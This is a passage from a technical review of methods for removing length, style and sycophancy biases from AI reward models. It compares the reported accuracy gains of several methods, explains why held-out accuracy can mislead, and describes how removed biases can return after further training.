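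Projecting h is the same as changing w, so a method can work on the reward head alone. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this for several failures at once, such as invented authority or missing caveats in legal answers. For each failure, it took good answers and flawed rewrites of similar length, kept the pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed version, and averaged the difference in h to get a direction. It then removed from w its component in the space spanned by these directions. Removing overlapping directions one at a time would not be enough, because a later removal can bring back part of a direction removed earlier.

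Editing with about 20 training pairs per failure raised accuracy on the targeted failures by 15 to 36 points across eight reward models. Fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, gave a smaller improvement in every model. Accuracy on the other failures changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points. Some of the targeted failures were sycophantic answers. This does not necessarily contradict Fein and colleagues, because HARVE's directions come from comparing a sound answer with a worse one, so they reflect quality as well as agreement. The benchmark does not test whether the edited models still accept correct suggestions.

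HARVE only removes failures specified in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to choose edits for each new dataset. It starts with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Using about 54,000 ordinary preference pairs, it trains a small encoder to turn the difference between two responses' vectors into a list of coordinates, and a decoder to reconstruct the difference from them. Each attribute has its own coordinate. The length coordinate, for example, is trained to track differences in word count, and to rise when a language model lengthens a response and fall when it shortens one. Another coordinate absorbs changes common to all the language model's rewrites, so that they don't count towards any attribute.

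The next step turns each coordinate z into an edit of the reward head:

C = Cov(h, z), w′ = w − λ [(w · C)/(C · C)] C.

C is the direction in which h tends to change when z does. If z were a yes-or-no label, C would point in the same direction as the difference of means, and the formula would be the earlier projection with λ in place of α. The choice of direction matters, since using the decoder's own direction for the attribute instead gave average gains of at most 0.6 points on any of the three benchmarks.

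BiasReducer chooses λ by trying 12 values between 0.125 and 2 and keeping the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out ordinary pairs by more than 2 points. This selection rule does not measure how much bias remains. Values above 1 reverse the score's dependence on the coordinate. For one reward model and benchmark, BiasReducer used λ = 1.5 for length, which turns a reward for length into a penalty half as large.

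For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the original scores vary with each coordinate, ranks them again by how much each edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. This requires responses and their scores but no preference labels. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and the other applies up to four in sequence within the same total budget of 2 points.

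The table gives mean accuracy (%) over five reward models. The baselines further fine-tune the trained reward models, either on RRM's mixed pairs or on rewrites that change one attribute.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on rewrites | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
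| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

With several edits, BiasReducer gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points over the original models. The stronger baseline, RRM fine-tuning, gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6. RRM was designed for training a reward model from the start, so this may not be its best use. It still beat BiasReducer on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. BiasReducer also used the benchmarks' responses, but not their labels, to select its edits. On JudgeBiasBench, it selected edits separately for seven subsets that each test one bias, a grouping that ordinary data would not have.

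A more serious problem is that two of the benchmarks cannot distinguish removing a bias from reversing it. Arena-StyleConflict consists of 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which voters preferred the shorter response, so a scorer that always picked the shorter one would score 100%. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench likewise favour a model that penalises elaborate answers. For one 8-billion-parameter model, an edit with λ = 1 raised accuracy on those comparisons by 22.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the weaker edit that the accuracy budget allowed. Stronger edits can look better on such tests even when they reduce accuracy too much elsewhere. Results on the easy comparisons would help show how much of the gain comes from reversing the bias.

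The coordinates may not match their names closely either, as their average correlation with the measured attributes was 0.55. For one reward model, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy as the most important attribute on RM-Bench, where the hard comparisons set correctness against length and formatting. The sycophancy edit may therefore be removing something more like style.

Training policies gives better evidence that the edits are useful. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, the one that had improved most on Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge responses to 100 new prompts. For a Qwen policy, needlessly wordy responses made up 53% of the total before training, 74% after training on the original scores and 58% after training on the edited ones. Quality was 4.29 out of 10 with the original scores and 4.53 with the edited ones.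 For a Llama policy, wordy responses fell from 70% to 55% with no change in quality. Sycophantic responses fell from 8 to 4 for Qwen and from 11 to 3 for Llama. This is encouraging, but the counts are small.

### Replacing individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues edit earlier parts of the network as well. They ran a reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and recorded each neuron's activation after the last token. They then computed the correlation between each neuron's activation and five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations, the method replaces the activation with its median over the 500 examples whenever the model scores a response. Comparing the scores of two responses then estimates which would score higher if those neurons had the same activations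 for both.

A search over how many neurons to replace for each attribute selected 1.7% of them in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX. The effect on bias was small. In GRM, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons on RM-Bench narrowed from 41.0 to 38.6 points. In FsfairX, it widened slightly, from 38.6 to 39.9. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids the loss of accuracy on easy comparisons that a length penalty causes. That is true, but an edit that changes so little will also do little harm to accuracy on easy comparisons.

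When the edited models labelled data for DPO, the policies' length-controlled win rates rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four combinations of policy and reward model. The change in labels plausibly explains the gains for GRM, which preferred the longer response in 51.7% of pairs after editing, down from 54.9%. For FsfairX, that share stayed at about 63% and the other four attributes barely changed, yet the win rates rose by about 2 points. Some of these gains may therefore be due to chance or to changes unrelated to the targeted biases.

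The method also shows roughly which parts of the network track these attributes. For almost all of them, the most strongly correlated neurons were mainly in early layers. The exception was word overlap in FsfairX, which the researchers tentatively attribute to summarization data in its training, where responses naturally repeat words from the prompt. Most of the neurons that tracked length were in the part of the attention layers that determines which earlier tokens the last token draws on.

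Features that require little understanding of the text, such as length, plausibly form in early layers, while sycophancy, which depends on whether the user is right, probably forms later. But a neuron that tracks length does not necessarily affect the score. To show that the early neurons cause the bias, researchers would have to replace only those neurons and compare the result with replacing the same number in later layers.

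## What debiasing does to agreement with human preferences

Preference accuracy on held-out pairs is an unreliable test of whether debiasing harmed a reward model or went too far, though developers often treat it as one. Accuracy can fall even when the correction is sound, because the held-out labels usually have the same skew toward long answers as the training data. It can also stay the same when the correction did harm, because an average can hide large changes in opposite directions.

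### A test with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and people chose the longer answer in 600 of them.

| Reward model | Correct when people chose the longer answer (600 pairs) | Correct when people chose the shorter answer (400 pairs) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 480 (80%) | 200 (50%) | 680 (68.0%) |
| Debiased | 420 (70%) | 256 (64%) | 676 (67.6%) |

The debiased model's overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points, which is within sampling error for a test this size. But it gained 14 points on pairs where length is misleading and lost 10 points on the others.

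Which model scores higher depends on how often the longer answer wins. If the longer and shorter answers had each won half the time, with the same accuracy in each column, the biased model would score 65% and the debiased one 67%. The two models tie when the longer answer wins 58.3% of the time. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, that share ranges from 55.7% for WebGPT to 63.1% for RLCD, so the choice of dataset alone could decide which model seems more accurate.

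It therefore helps to report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs, along with the unweighted average of the two accuracies. A scorer that only counts tokens averages 50%, however skewed the labels are.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

One possibility is that the test labels share the bias. Suppose that in 50 of the 600 pairs, annotators chose the longer answer only because it was longer, and the shorter one was better. Suppose the biased model agreed with the annotators on 45 of these pairs and the debiased model on 10. With corrected labels, the biased model would be right on 640 pairs and the debiased one on 706. In this case, a good reward model should disagree with some of the labels, and a small drop in accuracy is not a concern.

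The method may instead have removed real information. If all 600 labels are sound, perhaps because the longer answers include a necessary step, then the debiased model's 60 additional errors on those pairs are real. The original accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so telling the two cases apart requires other evidence.

New human labels can help if the new pairs differ mainly in the targeted attribute. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on corrective pairs, average disagreement with the human majority on such pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, so the improvement was not visible on that benchmark. But new annotators can share the bias. The attorneys in JudgmentBench may have done so, since their preference reversed when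 the weaker legal work was made longer.

Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to use length, as long as padding never leads it to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. On held-out maths problems, where correctness can be verified without relying on human preferences, their length edit reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007 across 64 attempts per problem. Best-of-N accuracy rose slightly, so the models' use of length had been contributing little to their accuracy on these problems. This may not hold for essays or advice, where completeness matters more and there is no final answer to check.

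Pairs of equal length are another option, and a regression can estimate accuracy on them when there are too few. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) fits

log-odds of preferring the right candidate = β₀ + β₁ · (difference in length),

so that σ(β₀) is the estimated accuracy at equal length. On a test of utilitarian judgements, all the reward models preferred longer candidates, with β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14 per token. At that rate, ten more tokens multiply the odds of being preferred by 2 to 4. Yet estimated accuracy at equal length was within 3 points of the raw figure. A strong preference for length can evidently have little effect on accuracy, for example when longer candidates are right about as often as they are wrong.

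All of these checks use a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can certify that a mitigation worked, even if the testers know the true reward of every response. A policy trained on the corrected scores will write different responses, on which the reward model may behave differently. A convincing evaluation therefore also has to train or select a policy.

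### Restoring length where it matters

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that debiasing methods lose accuracy because they treat length the same way for every prompt. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for detail, while a question about what gives garlic its spice needs only a short answer. The paper calls the first kind of prompt length-sensitive and the second length-neutral.

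Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), begins like ODIN, with a quality head and a length head on the same network. ODIN discards the length head after training, but ALBM keeps it and adds another linear head that reads the prompt and produces a weight g(x). The final score is

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + g(x) · r_L(x, y).

The final score equals the quality score when g(x) is zero and adds a bonus for longer answers when g(x) is large. The network learns g(x) from the preference pairs, so the prompts don't need labels. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the final score, which trains all three heads. It also applies the loss separately to the quality and length scores, so that each of those heads learns to predict preferences, and keeps ODIN's two penalties that help separate length from quality. Scoring a response takes only 0.75% longer than with an ordinary reward model.

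Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ODIN and with length balancing. They trained all the reward models on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the equal-weight figures calculated from the two columns before them.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen | Equal weight | Correlation of score with length |
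|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 58.2 | 0.51 |
| Length-balanced | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 | 59.2 | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | 57.9 | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 61.5 | −0.02 |

Length balancing lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points but raised equal-weight accuracy by 1.0, so the skew of the test set can account for the loss. Singhal and colleagues lost almost nine points with the same procedure on the same dataset, so training details matter. ODIN lowered overall accuracy by 4.3 points and did not improve equal-weight accuracy, which suggests that it lost some useful information here. Both models were more accurate when people chose the shorter answer, a sign of mild overcorrection. ALBM had the highest accuracy on both measures.

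These results don't show that ALBM recognizes which prompts call for length. Bu and colleagues classified test pairs by the label rather than the prompt, counting a pair as length-sensitive whenever the chosen answer was longer and length-neutral whenever it was shorter. A reward model with one moderate length bonus for every prompt might also score between the ordinary model and ODIN, but they did not test one.

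A better test of the idea uses questions from several Reddit communities, including academia, baking and legal advice. The researchers lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed between the two versions. A large change means the reward model relies heavily on length. Across four communities, ALBM's reliance on length followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary model's did, though four is too few to be conclusive.

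### The policies after PPO

Bu and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on ordinary scores. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won and lost; the rest were ties. The last two columns separate the prompts by whether annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter answer.

| Reward model | Average tokens | Won | Lost | Won and lost, longer chosen | Won and lost, shorter chosen |
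|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced | 125 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20, 0.56 | 0.30, 0.34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.22 |
| ALBM | 228 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.26 |

The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens, and the ordinary PPO policy's averaged 261. Length balancing produced answers much shorter than the starting model's, and their quality suffered. ODIN did better than the ordinary reward model on prompts where annotators had chosen the shorter answer and worse on the others. ALBM did better on both kinds of prompt, and its answers were 13% shorter than the ordinary policy's.

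ALBM's advantage could still be due to chance. The paper does not give the number of prompts, but every figure in the last two columns is a multiple of 0.02, as it would be with 50 prompts of each kind. With 100 comparisons, 37 wins against 28 losses would not be statistically significant, although 25 against 45 would be. GPT-4o may also favour longer answers, which would disadvantage all three debiased policies, especially the one trained with length balancing.

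In the paper's other accuracy tests, ALBM always did better than ODIN and length balancing but usually slightly worse than the ordinary model. It was more accurate than the ordinary model on Anthropic's dialogue data (65.1% against 63.4%) but less accurate on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%) and when the researchers built the reward models on Llama-3-8B (63.3% against 64.5%) or the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna (62.9% against 63.3%). With the larger Vicuna, ALBM reduced the correlation between length and score only from 0.27 to 0.22. The main argument for an adaptive length term is therefore that it avoids most of the accuracy loss of cruder corrections. There is weaker evidence that it improves on an uncorrected model's accuracy.

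### How much of the length effect is information

ALBM assumes that people sometimes have good reasons to prefer long answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tries to separate those reasons from length. It treats the quality of an answer as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and tone, and does not depend on length. Information mass usually grows with length, but the paper measures it by conditional entropy, which does not increase when a text repeats itself.

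GPT-4 evidently does not prefer an answer just because it is longer. In one experiment, it compared ordinary responses with the same responses repeated three times, and the repeated versions won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost clearly, even though their entropy was similar to that of ordinary answers.

In the human study, 25 people who worked with language models in the tech industry compared answers that GPT-4 wrote under different instructions with two kinds of reference answer. One was GPT-4's ordinary answer, and GPT-4 wrote the other to fall within the same 200-word range as the answer being tested. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate, which is based on GPT-4's comparisons of the tested answers with the ordinary ones.

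| Instruction | Human win rate against ordinary answers (%) | Human win rate against answers of similar length (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be brief | 10.8 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 58.9 | 49.4 |

Matching the lengths moved each human win rate about halfway toward 50%, so roughly half of the preference for detailed answers and half of the dislike of brief ones went away. Longer references usually contain more information too, so it would be wrong to call that half bias. The estimate is rough, since the matched references were new texts whose quality may have differed in other ways.

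The paper criticizes the length-controlled win rate for being far from the human win rate against ordinary answers. That comparison seems unfair, because the adjustment is supposed to estimate what would happen at equal length. The adjusted win rate differs from the human results at similar length by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, much less than the 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3 points the paper reports. The 9.5-point error is still worrying, because people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers even at similar length, while by the adjusted win rate they were no better than ordinary ones. Many debiasing papers judge their policies by this measure, which may undervalue answers that are long for a good reason.

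Longer answers win more often only up to a point. In another test, GPT-4 wrote answers in five length ranges and judged them against its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers under 200 words to 71.2% for those of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for those of 800 to 1,000. The entropy measure kept rising, but more and more slowly, increasing by 51 units between average lengths of 146 and 355 words and by 9 between 708 and 913. The paper suggests that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. A fixed penalty per token cannot fit this pattern.

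Ten open reward models all gave detailed answers the highest average score and brief answers the lowest. The paper presents this as length bias, but its human participants ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order. A reward model that scored all three equally would look less biased when bias is measured by the correlation between score and length, but it would agree less with people.

### Accuracy before and after debiasing

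The table below includes only results from studies that tested a corrected and an uncorrected model on the same data. For fine-tuning on corrective pairs, the "before" figure comes from a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary pairs. The middle column gives the approximate share of test pairs in which the longer response is the right one. Where no figure is available for the test split, the column gives the share for the whole dataset. A dash means the share is unknown.

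| Method | Test set | Longer response is right (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | OpenAssistant | 66 | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Length balancing | Stack | 60 | 70.0 | 61.9 |
| FiMi-RM, Qwen2.5-7B | Held-out dialogue pairs | 58 | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Random pairing | WebGPT | 56 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| Length balancing, re-test | WebGPT | 56 | 62.2 | 59.1 |
| ODIN, re-test | WebGPT | 56 | 62.2 | 57.9 |
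| ALBM | WebGPT | 56 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| Score calibration, mean of two models | RM-Bench | about 50, by design | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| RRM, Gemma-2-9B | RewardBench | 40 | 79.1 | 83.5 |
| Crome, Gemma-2-9B | RewardBench | 40 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits, mean of five models | Arena-StyleConflict | 0 | 32.8 | 50.8 |
| Fine-tuning on corrective pairs, mean of three models | JudgeBench | – | 64.2 | 64.3 |
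| Length projection, mean of five models | RewardBench 2 | – | 70.1 | 69.3 |

Accuracy mostly fell on test sets where longer answers tend to be right and rose on those where shorter answers do, as expected from the 1,000-pair example. The test sets explain only part of this, because the methods also differ, and RRM and Crome added many training pairs. Gains need as much scrutiny as losses, particularly BiasReducer's 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict. Liu and colleagues built that test only from pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting, so it cannot reveal overcorrection.

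## Why a removed bias comes back

A developer can remove a length bias, confirm on held-out data that it is gone, and still end up with a system that picks answers by their length. The correction may not work for the comparisons the system makes, or the policy may start producing responses the correction never covered. Part of the bias may also have remained, or later training may restore it.

### A correction fitted across prompts

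Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the calibration of Huang and colleagues, which estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the estimated effect. They drew 64 responses to each prompt from a small Llama model, fitted the correction on some prompts and tested it on others. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the correction almost eliminated the bias as measured by the correlation between length and score, pooled over all responses. The average size of this correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

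But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt. The table gives the within-prompt correlations before and after calibration. The length-adjusted win rate compares the responses picked after calibration with those picked before, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K (maths) | Win rate, AlpacaEval (%) | Accuracy, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
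| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2 | 65.8 → 66.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7 | 71.5 → 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1 | 68.3 → 68.3 |

Calibration worked for DeBERTa, which had the strongest bias. After calibration, the four newer models all had negative correlations on AlpacaEval, three of them further from zero than before. On the maths problems, all five models had positive correlations, and those of the four newer models were larger than before.

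Suppose, for example, that a reward model scores two answers to a factual question and two essays for another prompt, and a developer subtracts a straight line fitted to all four scores.

| Prompt | Tokens | Score | Fitted line | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Factual question | 200 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Essay | 400 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Essay | 500 | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |

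Within each prompt, 100 extra tokens originally added 0.1 to the score. The fitted line rises by 0.4 per 100 tokens, mostly because the essay prompt has both longer responses and higher scores. Subtracting the line brings the correlation across all four responses to exactly zero, but within each prompt, 100 extra tokens now lower the score by 0.3, so the bias toward short answers is stronger than the original bias toward long ones.

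On the maths problems, calibration favoured the newer models' longer solutions, so the fitted curves must have sloped mostly downward. This may be because harder problems lead to longer attempts and lower scores, but the researchers did not test this.

Subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting would avoid the problem. In the example, the line would then rise by 0.1 per 100 tokens, the true effect within each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this centring but did not include a centred version of the calibration in their re-test. They also used the default correction strength for every reward model, so some tuning might have reduced the damage. Fein and colleagues fitted their projection within prompts, and it avoided this problem on AlpacaEval.

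The new correlations had uneven practical effects. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points of accuracy on the maths problems, while Skywork-Llama-8B lost none despite a similar correlation. On AlpacaEval, the picks made after calibration were significantly worse for two models and significantly better for two others, always by less than 2 points.

### Responses outside the fitting data

A correction can also fail because the policy's responses change during training. Suppose a reward model adds nothing to the score for the first 400 tokens of a response and 0.005 for each token after that. A developer who estimates the length bias from responses of at most 400 tokens will find nothing to subtract. If the policy occasionally writes a 600-token response, that response gains 1.0 from length alone, and training makes such responses more common.

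*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports an early DPO experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data and on human comparisons of summaries. In the dialogue data, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. Ordinary DPO amplified this small difference, producing answers about twice as long, well beyond the usual lengths in the data.

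Their remedy was to add a length term to the loss:

−log σ(u + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)),

where u is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, |y| is a response's length in tokens, and α is a constant set in advance. If the chosen response is longer, the added term already accounts for part of its win, so the pair changes the policy less. If it is shorter, the pair changes the policy more.

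Park and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the implicit reward was explained by length. On the preference data, length had little or no correlation with the implicit reward, and the correlation was negative with a strong penalty. On answers the trained policies wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance at β = 0.1, a range that seems to include runs without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues counted only the penalized runs, at all three values of β, and reported 19% to 37% in 11 of 12 settings. A developer who checked the implicit reward only on the preference data would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

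These percentages probably overstate the bias. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each term measures how much more probable the policy makes that token than the reference model does. These terms are positive on average for text the policy generated, so longer answers get a higher total even if the policy has no bias toward length.

The policies also behaved better than one would expect from the percentages. With the penalty, their answers were only slightly longer than the starting model's. In one dialogue run, ordinary DPO almost doubled answer length within the first tenth of a pass over the data, and its win rate then stopped improving. The penalized run kept improving over two passes with little change in length. The remaining dependence on length would matter more if someone used the implicit reward to select answers or to label pairs for another round. Lamparth and colleagues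 point to a separate 2024 experiment with ordinary DPO in which a wider search for high-reward summaries produced extremely long ones.

A correction can still work on data unlike the data it was computed from. Fein and colleagues computed their hedging direction from short question-and-answer templates, then applied the edit to the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. In the 257 comparisons where the edit changed the reward model's preference, GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The originally preferred responses averaged 2.40 and the newly preferred ones averaged 3.29, so the edit still reduced the penalty on hedging.

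A developer can sometimes predict how a policy will drift before training it. If the test responses come from the reference policy, the developer can weight each one by exp(r/β), rescale the weights within each prompt, and compute the weighted average length. By the exact solution given earlier, this estimates the average length under the optimized policy. Lamparth and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. A correction is also least likely to hold on those responses.

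### What remains after removing one direction

A correction may remove only part of the bias, even on familiar responses. After Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models to reduce length bias, the models still chose the longer version more often than people did.

A small remaining bias can matter once a policy is trained on the score. If a correction removes 90% of a length bonus of 0.005 per token, a response 200 tokens longer than another of equal quality still scores 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimized policy's odds of producing the longer response rather than the shorter one are 2.7 times the reference policy's.

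Fein and colleagues used iterative null-space projection to see how much a projection can leave behind. They trained a linear classifier to tell padded solutions from unpadded ones using the reward model's final-layer vectors, removed the direction the classifier had used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They did the same for hedging and for the position of the correct answer in a list. The table shows the percentage of random pairs, with one example of each kind, that the classifier ranked in the right order before and after the removal. Guessing would give 50%.

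| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7 → 60.8 | 81.2 → 52.5 | 65.3 → 51.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 100.0 → 77.0 | 100.0 → 51.6 | 88.9 → 51.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 100.0 → 65.5 | 93.1 → 56.1 | 93.5 → 52.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6 → 50.9 | 100.0 → 54.6 | 88.8 → 53.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.9 → 58.7 | 86.9 → 52.4 | 64.2 → 51.6 |

Removing one direction eliminated nearly all the linearly readable information about hedging and position. Length was harder to remove, especially from the smallest Skywork model, which probably represents it along several directions. Sycophancy had no clear direction to remove.

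Information that a classifier can read doesn't necessarily affect the score. After the length edit, padding still reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy more than any other model's, even though the second classifier did barely better than chance on that model. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B lost less than half as much accuracy, despite having the most readable length information left. The two tests also removed slightly different directions, since the edit used the difference of means and the classifier learned its own direction.

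The remaining information matters more if someone trains the reward model again. Editing the last layer doesn't change the earlier layers, where Shinoda and colleagues found most of the neurons that track length. Further training could therefore reconnect length to the score without the model having to relearn how to measure it.

### Leanings inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's biases may come from the language model it was built on. Correcting the finished reward model doesn't change that base model, so the next reward model built on it starts with the same biases.

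The best evidence concerns values, not length or sycophancy. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about communion, such as "love", higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 2.3 agency words for the Llama models and none for the Gemma models. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

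The ten models also differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, built on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many pairs.

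Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. Christian and colleagues trained all their own models with adapters, and full fine-tuning might have removed more of the gap.

Length bias and sycophancy could plausibly carry over in the same way, but this is unproven. The closest evidence comes from the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested, which share a training procedure but have different base models. Padding a correct solution reduced accuracy almost twice as much in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version as in the Llama version. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so the difference could also be due to chance in training.

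### Which biases survive an adapter

A bias that comes from pretraining might also be harder to train away. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models rather than reward models, and for a different kind of bias, where a model keeps giving the same answer when many would do. For instance, when asked to choose a random popular butterfly, Olmo-3-7B said "Monarch" all 30 times.

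They asked each of 4,442 such questions directly 30 times, then once in each of 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They counted a model as biased on a question if it gave the same answer in more than 65% of the direct trials. They called the bias deep if that answer's share of the direct trials times its share of the scenarios exceeded 0.40, and shallow otherwise.

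Deep biases came mostly from pretraining. They affected 9.8% of questions in the pretrained Olmo model and 12.6% after all later training, while shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The most persistent answers were the most likely to match the pretrained model's top answer.

The researchers then trained an adapter on 60 other questions of this kind, each paired with many different valid answers. Another method changed only the model's standing instructions. The table gives the percentage of all questions with each kind of bias.

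| Olmo-3-7B after instruction tuning | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| New standing instructions | 9.2 | 19.2 |
| Adapter | 6.3 | 14.7 |

The adapter removed similar shares of the deep and shallow biases, 42% and 41%, so there is no sign that deep biases were harder for it to remove. Vo and colleagues conclude that they were, because the adapter reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but shallow biases were more than twice as common to begin with. The new instructions did remove a smaller share of the deep biases, 15% compared with 23%. Some deep biases may also have become shallow instead of disappearing, which would not show in the totals.

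If all the corrective pairs used to train a reward model come from similar prompts, the bias may disappear on those prompts and remain elsewhere. Measuring the bias again in different contexts, such as emails or tutoring sessions instead of isolated questions, would reveal this.

### Retraining on data with the same skew

Developers regularly retrain reward models on new preference data, and new data usually has the same skew as the old. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer response would match 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, a separately collected dataset.

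Further training with the usual Bradley–Terry loss pushes a corrected reward model back towards favoring length. Suppose the longer response wins 57% of the time and the network has no other way to tell the responses apart. The loss is lowest when the longer response scores log(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28, higher, so training a model that gives no credit for length will add some. Better features can explain part of the preference for longer responses, but Singhal and colleagues found that length is easy to learn and that reward models learn little from most pairs.

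Whether a removed bias comes back depends partly on how the developer removed it. A penalty in the training loss keeps working as long as it stays in the loss. A developer can repeat a projection after retraining, but needs to recompute the direction because the representations have changed. Further training can undo an edit saved in the reward head by changing the head's weights.

Literature searches turned up no experiment that trained a debiased reward model further on ordinary preference data and then measured the bias again. The nearest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who trained three uncorrected reward models further on ordinary preference pairs. All three got worse on a sycophancy test, but mixing in corrective pairs prevented this in two of them. Keeping some corrective pairs in every later round of training therefore seems sensible, although nobody appears to have tested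 how many are needed.

Repeated training of the policy raises a similar problem. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a length penalty in iterative DPO, which trains a policy over several rounds. The penalty reduced the average answer length by only about 1%, from 1,709 to 1,689. A stronger penalty might have shortened answers more, so this is weak evidence that the bias resists correction, but it shows that using a length penalty during training doesn't guarantee much shorter answers.

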